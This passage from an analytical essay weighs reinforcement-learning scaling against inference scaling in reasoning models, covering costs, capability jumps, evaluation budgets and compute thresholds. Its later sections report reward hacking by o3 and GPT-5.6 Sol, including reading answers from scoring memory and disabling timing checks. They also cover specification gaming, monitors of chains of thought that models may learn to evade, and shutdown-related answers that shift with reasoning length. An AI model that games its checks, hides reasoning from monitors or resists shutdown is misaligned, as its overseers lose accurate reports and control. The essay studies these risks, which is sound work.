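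R1-Zero's run had not quite reached the limit at which the slope halves, because its chains did not start from zero. They started at 500 tokens and grew by one token per step, so the first 800 steps used 720,000 tokens for each attempt in a batch, and the first 8,000 used 36 million. Ten times the steps therefore took 50 times as many tokens, which reduces the slope to 59% of what it would have been with chains of constant length.

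If o1's chains grew as R1-Zero's did, their growth could account for much of the slope Ord saw. A developer could save some compute by limiting chain length, but Khatri and colleagues' experiment suggests that this can lower the performance ceiling. The reader expected RL to need 1.5 to 2 times as many tenfold increases in compute as pretraining for the same gain, not the three times implied by Ord's million. By the reader's estimate, one GPT-sized step would take 1,000 to 10,000 times as much RL compute.

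### Agreement on the shape

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sounded much more optimistic in Patel's February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He said that other companies had reported performance on mathematics contests rising log-linearly with the length of RL training, and that Anthropic saw the same pattern on "a wide variety of RL tasks". He thought RL was scaling in the same way as pretraining.

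Ord, too, found a log-linear gain on the o1 chart. Amodei did not give a slope, so his statement doesn't contradict Ord's estimate. They differ over how steep the line is and what the gains are worth. Amodei expects RL on many kinds of task to produce general abilities, much as pretraining on a wide range of web text did for GPT-2. If so, a tenfold increase would have benefits far beyond the exam used to measure it. Ord did not try to value those wider benefits in his calculation.

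Others have since reported similar trends. Microsoft AI (2026), in its report on the model MAI-Thinking-1, describes an RL system built for "sustained log-linear climbs over many thousands of steps". Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents at Google DeepMind to play two video games, with no language model involved, for *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*. They compared agents by which scored higher on the same levels and converted the results to Elo ratings. Each tenfold increase in compute added 224 points in one game and 241 in the other, enough to beat an agent with a tenth of the compute nearly 80% of the time. The Elo trend predicted results at much larger budgets, but average game scores were not predictable in this way. Whether RL appears to scale smoothly therefore depends partly on the choice of score. Zheng and colleagues also doubt that any one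 law holds for every task.

Even with a suitable score, a straight line is a risky basis for a forecast. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model twice, once on mathematics problems alone and once with some programming problems added. Over the first 200 steps, a straight line and an S-curve fitted the results almost equally well. They continued both runs to 350 steps, nearly doubling the compute. The mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line, while the mixed run began to level off. If forecasts can diverge within one doubling of compute, a forecast that spans four tenfold increases is much less reliable.

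The slope also depends on what the model learned before RL. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied this with small models trained to solve chess puzzles, since repeating both stages many times with large language models would cost too much. Their law is

accuracy = f(pretraining loss) + g × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref),

where C is RL compute, C_ref is a fixed reference amount, and g is the gain from each tenfold increase. A lower pretraining loss meant higher accuracy at the same RL compute. The slope g rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens. Both patterns reappeared when they trained a language model with 1 billion parameters on mathematics.

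They also asked how to divide a fixed training budget between pretraining and RL. On small budgets, nearly all of it should go to pretraining. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. This gives developers a reason to keep increasing RL along with pretraining, even if RL alone has poor returns. But the calculation leaves out the cost of using the model, so developers can't use it to decide whether to spend the money on inference instead.

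### What a tenfold increase in RL buys

"Ten times as much RL" is itself ambiguous. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, break down the compute for generating training answers as

problems per batch × attempts per problem × number of updates.

Accuracy rose quickly and then levelled off with few attempts per problem, but rose slowly at first and for longer with more attempts, so the best number of attempts grew with the budget. Raising the number from 512 to as many as 2,048 brought no further benefit. A developer who trains for longer without changing the number of attempts may therefore get a flatter curve than necessary. OpenAI has not said what it varied along the axis of its o1 chart.

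Scoring the answers can take a large part of the compute budget too. In Wilhelm and Kao's *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026), when simple rules scored the answers, a 3-billion-parameter model reached its highest training reward with about 72% of compute going to updates. When a second model scored the reasoning step by step, that share fell to about 44%, partly because the scoring itself used compute. On separate mathematics tests, settings with more updates often did best under either kind of scoring. The split a developer chooses, and the return it sees on RL, can therefore depend on whether it tries to raise training reward or test scores.

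### Falling prices

Epoch AI's other objection is that per-use costs fall over time. Reaching about 27% on FrontierMath took 43 million output tokens with OpenAI's o4-mini in April 2025 and about 5 million with GPT-5.2 in December. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimates that costs generally fall by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 a year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost $500 two years later.

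Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found a similar trend by multiplying the number of tokens models used on benchmarks by the price per token. Counting tokens matters for reasoning models, which can be cheap per token but expensive per answer. Between April 2024 and late 2025, the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year. On GPQA Diamond, the yearly factor ranged from 1.7 for the lowest scores to 31 for the highest. After allowing for cheaper hardware and using only open models, whose prices should reflect costs more closely, they attribute a factor of about 3 a year to better algorithms.

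Over the same period, the cost of running a benchmark on the models available at the time stayed flat or rose, because newer models were larger and wrote longer chains of thought. These two trends largely reconcile Epoch AI with Ord, since the price of matching last year's performance soon drops sharply while the best available performance gets little or no cheaper.

Cheaper tokens also favour RL less clearly than one might expect. In the worked example, if the price of an answer falls to a fifth of a cent and the cost of RL stays the same, the later break-even point rises from 45 billion questions to 225 billion. In practice, RL should get cheaper too, since much of its cost is generating answers. Some of the price fall also comes from training small models to imitate large ones, or from training them for longer, as Roberts and colleagues recommend. In those cases, a one-off training expense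 has replaced part of what users would have paid on every question.

### The forecast a year later

Ord predicted that RL would stop being cheap to scale, not that it would stop working. Laboratories rarely publish their RL compute, so outsiders can't recalculate the slope for models released since GPT-5, but total spending gives a rough idea of the pace of scaling. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page reported that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If RL keeps a constant share of that spending and the price of compute does not change, a tenfold increase in RL compute takes between 20 and 25 months. On the o1 slope, that increase would add about 16 points on an exam like the AIME. A millionfold increase would take 10 to 13 years, if spending could grow that fast for so long. Cheaper hardware and better algorithms would shorten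 these times, but once RL makes up a large part of the budget, it can no longer grow much faster than the budget as a whole.

The other half of the forecast, that gains would need many more tokens, has held up well. The UK's AI Security Institute found that the best current models completed much longer cybersecurity tasks when it raised their budgets to 50 million tokens. Tillman (2026) writes in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* that some models now keep improving with more compute per task than they ever used in training. Tillman calls this "compute extrapolation" and considers it more recent than inference scaling in general.

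It could also change the relative costs of training and inference. R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts during training, which would total about 48 billion tokens at 9,000 tokens each, or 5.3 trillion at a million each. If a model has to train at the lengths it will later use, longer chains raise the cost of both RL and each answer. If it can learn on shorter tasks and keep improving well beyond that length, the developer avoids much of the training cost, and only the users who need very long runs pay for them.

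## What the distinction changes in arguments about sudden jumps and alignment

Some arguments about AI risk depend on sudden jumps in capability. A new training method could make models much more capable within months, and evidence that earlier models were safe might not apply to the new ones. Reasoning models are an obvious test case because they came with a new training method and, by Ho and Berg's estimate, a gain equivalent to using about ten times as much pretraining compute.

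The two claims support different parts of the argument about sudden jumps and alignment. Adding inference compute leaves the weights unchanged, and capability generally rises smoothly as compute increases, so the main danger is that tests run with little compute miss what someone with much more could do with the model. RL changes the weights by rewarding new behaviour, so safety tests on the old weights may be a poor guide to the new ones.

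### Whether there was a jump

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score, scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, though it warns that estimates from before 2023 are very uncertain. A faster trend like this gives developers and governments more time to react than a sudden jump of the same eventual size.

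Reasoning models could still be the cause, even though April 2024 is five months before OpenAI announced o1. If the analysis fitted two lines that meet at a bend, an upward jump in the data would make the bend appear too early. Suppose the index rose by 8 points a year until September 2024, jumped 3 points, and then rose by 15 points a year. The second line, if extended backwards, would meet the first about five months earlier, in April.

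A later analysis, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), did find a step. It fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress and checked how well each predicted later results. On three measures, separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models fit best. The reasoning models had a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast. Several smooth, accelerating curves also did well, so the evidence for a step is weaker than the evidence for a faster pace.

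Individual scores from Epoch AI show how large the step might have been.

| Model | Release | Index score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | fixed by definition |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 135.8 | 132.2–139.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, updated | October 2024 | 134.3 | 129.9–138.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 133.1 | 128.6–135.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | 137.3–140.8 |

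When it came out, o1-preview led the best ordinary model by about 6 points, or five months of progress at the later pace. Six weeks later, an ordinary model from Anthropic was within 2 points of it, well inside the uncertainty. The jump at DeepSeek was clearer, with R1 scoring nearly 7 points more than DeepSeek-V3, which came from the same base model and was less than a month older. A new method can therefore produce a sharp jump at one company while the trend in the best score across all companies changes only gradually.

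None of this evidence separates the claim about inference scaling from the claim about RL scaling. Epoch AI notes that within the same few months, developers scaled up inference compute, used more RL and had models write out their reasoning. Its fourth measure, a machine-learning test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML allows five attempts at working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent RL has not focused on such conditions. These limits also restrict inference compute, so the result fits either claim. It may also mean little, since only about a year of WeirdML data predates reasoning models. The three measures that showed acceleration lean towards programming and mathematics, where automatic checks help both RL and inference scaling.

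### Tests with small budgets

In his 2026 Stanford lecture, Brown called safety evaluations "broken" because they typically have budgets below $100, while a determined state could easily spend $10 million on inference, more than 100,000 times as much. In a conference talk the same year, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, he proposed measuring performance at a range of budgets. He also proposed updating preparedness frameworks, the rules developers use to decide what precautions a model needs, to account for heavy use of inference.

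AISI's tests show that evaluations with small token budgets can miss some of what models can do. Models solved about 8% of its narrower cybersecurity tasks only when given 10 million tokens or more. No model completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens. Average scores rise smoothly with the token budget, but success on a particular task can appear quite suddenly at a certain budget. Longer tasks also need more tokens, from thousands for a minute of human work to millions for an hour and billions for a week. A fixed limit therefore rules out the longest tasks first, and those may well matter most for safety.

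The token limit also affects estimates of progress. AISI measured the trend in how long a task models can complete, and for models from the past year it was about 60% steeper with a limit of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. Evaluators who kept the lower limit for a year and then raised it would see what looked like a sudden jump, even though the improvement had built up over several models.

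Small token budgets can also hide gains from training. By Ord's estimate, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 49 points higher than its predecessor on the mock AIME, but only 4 points higher when using the same number of tokens. A tester who compared the models at that token count would have concluded that the new weights were hardly more capable.

Testing at $10 million is rarely practical. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that larger security tests are becoming too expensive to build, and that outside researchers often share a single access point with usage limits and may have only days before a release. Brown proposes projecting results from smaller budgets instead, but AISI lists whether cheaper runs can predict performance at high budgets as an open question. Even an apparent plateau can mislead because it may come from a time limit or a cap on the number of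 turns, as McFadyen and colleagues note.

Brown also sees an advantage in expensive runs, which can reveal abilities before those abilities become cheap. His example is a capability that costs $1 million today and $100 next year. Prices have not fallen nearly that fast. If they fell tenfold a year, the drop would take four years, leaving more time to prepare.

### Thresholds and hidden progress

Laws that single out models by training compute have a similar weakness. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 operations, and a US executive order, since revoked, used 10^26. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Ord warned that more inference could lift a model from below a threshold to the level of models above it. His rule of thumb, with each term counted in factors of ten, is

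effective compute = pretraining compute + 0.7 × increase in inference compute.

A model trained with 10^24 operations and run with 10,000 times the usual inference compute gains the equivalent of 0.7 × 4, or 2.8, factors of ten in training compute, so it should perform about as well as a model trained with 10^27. Ord acknowledged that many methods level off long before that, but expected them to level off later in future, since OpenAI had already shown o3 using 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model.

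Later evidence supports the exchange rate between training and inference compute but makes training-compute thresholds look less obsolete. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds that cutting training compute by a factor of 10 requires about 25 times as much inference compute. That is almost exactly Ord's ratio of 0.7 orders of magnitude of training per order of magnitude of inference. But models with more training compute scored higher at every inference budget, so the best performance still requires a large training run.

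Ord also gives reasons to expect a gentler jump if the gain comes from inference. A model that needs 100 times as much compute per task can run on only 1% as many tasks at once when it first appears. The first systems to match human workers might cost more than the workers, in which case researchers could study them before they changed the economy. Stolen weights would be worth less, since the thief would still have to pay for inference. Ord made the same argument about models that anyone can download, though in his later revision, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), he says only that their importance would fall "somewhat".

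In Forethought's essay, the scenario for a sudden jump uses inference compute during training. A developer lets a model think for a long time, trains a new model to reach the same answers without the thinking, and repeats the process, much as DeepMind did with search in AlphaGo Zero. The resulting model could be very capable even with little inference compute. Ord did not know whether this would work for language models. If it did, a company could improve its best models many times internally before outsiders saw all the progress at once, because the EU threshold requires oversight only at deployment. The jump would be worse if each copy of the model needed little compute, since the company could run many copies from the first day.

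Inference scaling could lead to either a gradual rise in capability or a sudden jump, depending on whether users pay for the extra compute on every task or the developer uses it to produce new weights.

### Reward hacking

The o1 announcement contained an early sign of the danger from RL. OpenAI mentioned "interesting instances of reward hacking" among its safety results. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task or its scoring. RL could encourage this because, if a program that tricks the tests earns the same reward as one that works, training makes both more likely.

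METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives detailed examples from o3 in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). METR asked o3 to write fast code for a graphics processor. Instead, o3 wrote a program that found the correct answer in the scoring software's memory, returned it, and disabled the timing check. On another task, o3 changed what "equals" meant so that any answer matched the right one.

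An early version of o3 hacked 0.7% of runs on METR's broad set of software tasks, but every run on one AI research task. Hacking was over 43 times as common on the research tasks as on the broad set, perhaps because o3 could read the scoring code in the research tasks. Misunderstanding doesn't explain the hacking, because when METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its plans to hack followed the user's intention, it answered "no" each time. Telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference on the task where METR tried it. When METR presented that task as helping scientists with real research, o3 still planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs.

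Reward hacking did not begin with reasoning models. METR also found it in five runs by the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is not a reasoning model. METR had not measured how often each model hacked, but had the impression that o3 did so substantially more than earlier models.

The problem has continued, and it now interferes with measuring capability. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. The Decoder reports that METR's estimate of how long a task the model can complete ranges from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR counts the cheating. METR considers none of these figures reliable. Evaluators could easily find or miss a sudden jump because of how they score runs like these.

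*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) comes closest to separating the effect of RL from the effect of longer thinking. It introduces eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something its user would not want. In one, the task description file is empty, and the model can invent an answer that passes a loose format check. In another, one of the tests for a program expects a wrong result, so the program can pass every test only by violating the specification.

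The first comparison covered four pairs of open models before and after RL. In every pair, the later model exploited the flaws more often, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in coding settings and 43% in the others. Some of this reflects greater ability, since the earlier models sometimes could not get far enough in a task to cheat. The increase was smallest in the one pair whose earlier model had already learned to imitate long chains of thought. That pair is therefore least affected by a change in how the models reason, though its later stage also included training on preferences.

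They then varied the thinking effort of six finished models. All six cheated more at high effort than at low, but the differences were small, and for three models the error bars overlapped. The two Claude models cheated as much or more with no reasoning. RL therefore seems to matter more than reasoning length. But the effort tests used different models from the RL tests, so they don't show how the pre-RL models would have behaved with more tokens.

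RL may also strengthen a behaviour only if the model already shows it occasionally. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), most off-the-shelf models did not learn to exploit a flawed reward during RL. After fine-tuning on another model's answers, which included some hacks, they did learn to exploit it, and their genuine performance often got worse as the hacking spread. RL likewise strengthens useful habits, such as checking, once the model shows them now and then. A developer who distils a reasoning model could pass on its bad habits along with its skills, even without any RL.

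### Safety scores that improved

A change in the weights can also make a model safer. The o1 announcement compared o1-preview with GPT-4o on several tests, some using jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training).

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Safe answers to standard harmful prompts | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| Safe answers to jailbreaks and difficult cases | 71.4% | 93.4% |
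| Safe answers to jailbreaks collected from people | 77.0% | 96.0% |
| StrongREJECT, a jailbreak test (score out of 1) | 0.22 | 0.84 |
| Answers given to harmless borderline requests | 91.0% | 93.0% |

A model could improve every row but the last by refusing nearly everything, and the last row shows that o1-preview did not do this. OpenAI attributes the gains to teaching the model its safety rules and how to reason about them in context. This change in training also depends on the chain of thought, and the table does not separate the effects of the two. The table does show that old evidence can become too pessimistic as well as too optimistic.

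These results don't contradict METR's, because refusing to help with a crime and finishing a programming task honestly are different behaviours. Training can improve one while making the other worse, so a developer needs fresh evidence about both.

OpenAI also hoped that chains of thought would let people monitor what a model was planning, if the chains were faithful and readable. METR had encouraging results with o3. It wrote instructions for a classifier, which OpenAI ran on 2,752 of METR's past queries, and METR's staff confirmed that the chains it flagged discussed reward hacking. But *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes work in which RL made models rely more on hints in a prompt without a matching increase in how often they admitted it. METR warns that penalising hacking that a monitor catches could teach a model to hide it, and prefers fixing the flaw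 in the scoring. A longer chain gives the monitor more to read, but the reliability of that text depends partly on how the model was trained.

### When longer thinking changes behaviour

Even if the inference claim is right, a model with unchanged weights may behave differently when it thinks longer. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for exceptions to the general view that longer thinking makes models more capable and more robust. They cite earlier work for that view, including a 2025 paper by Zaremba and others.

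The researchers varied the length of reasoning in two ways. They asked for different amounts of it, using token budgets and phrases such as "think harder", and they also let each model answer five times and compared its shorter answers with its longer ones. With longer reasoning, accuracy did not fall on standard arithmetic tests, but it did fall on some tasks designed to mislead. In one, they told the model that it had an apple and an orange, added irrelevant mathematics, and asked how many fruits it had. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as it reasoned for longer. With five distractions, DeepSeek-R1's longest answers were right about 30% of the time, compared with 70% for its shortest. The DeepSeek-R1 result is weaker evidence that longer reasoning causes errors, because a long answer may be a sign that the model was already confused.

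On another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. When Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, it relied less on hours of study, the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress. A few worked examples in the prompt largely corrected this, so the model could do better without any change to its weights.

Gema and colleagues also gave the models 15 sets of multiple-choice questions about behaviour relevant to safety. One set was about being switched off, with questions such as whether the model is okay with being unplugged in favour of a better assistant. As its reasoning grew longer, Claude Sonnet 4 went from accepting this in 60% of its answers to 47%. For o3 the share rose slightly, from 72% to 76%, and for R1 it stayed at about 71%. Most of the other sets showed flat or noisy trends.

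This is modest evidence. The questions measure what a model writes about being switched off, which may differ from what it would do, and Sonnet 4 often questioned whether its stated preference was real. The requests for more thinking also changed the prompt, so the extra tokens may not be the only cause. Still, a 13-point change with the same weights shows that a safety result can depend on the thinking budget. A developer who tested only short answers would have judged Sonnet 4 more favorably than one who tested long answers, and o3 less favorably.

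Gema and colleagues therefore recommend safety tests across the full range of reasoning lengths. Such testing will become harder as runs get longer. Brown says the only way to be sure how a model will behave after a month of work is to run it for a month.
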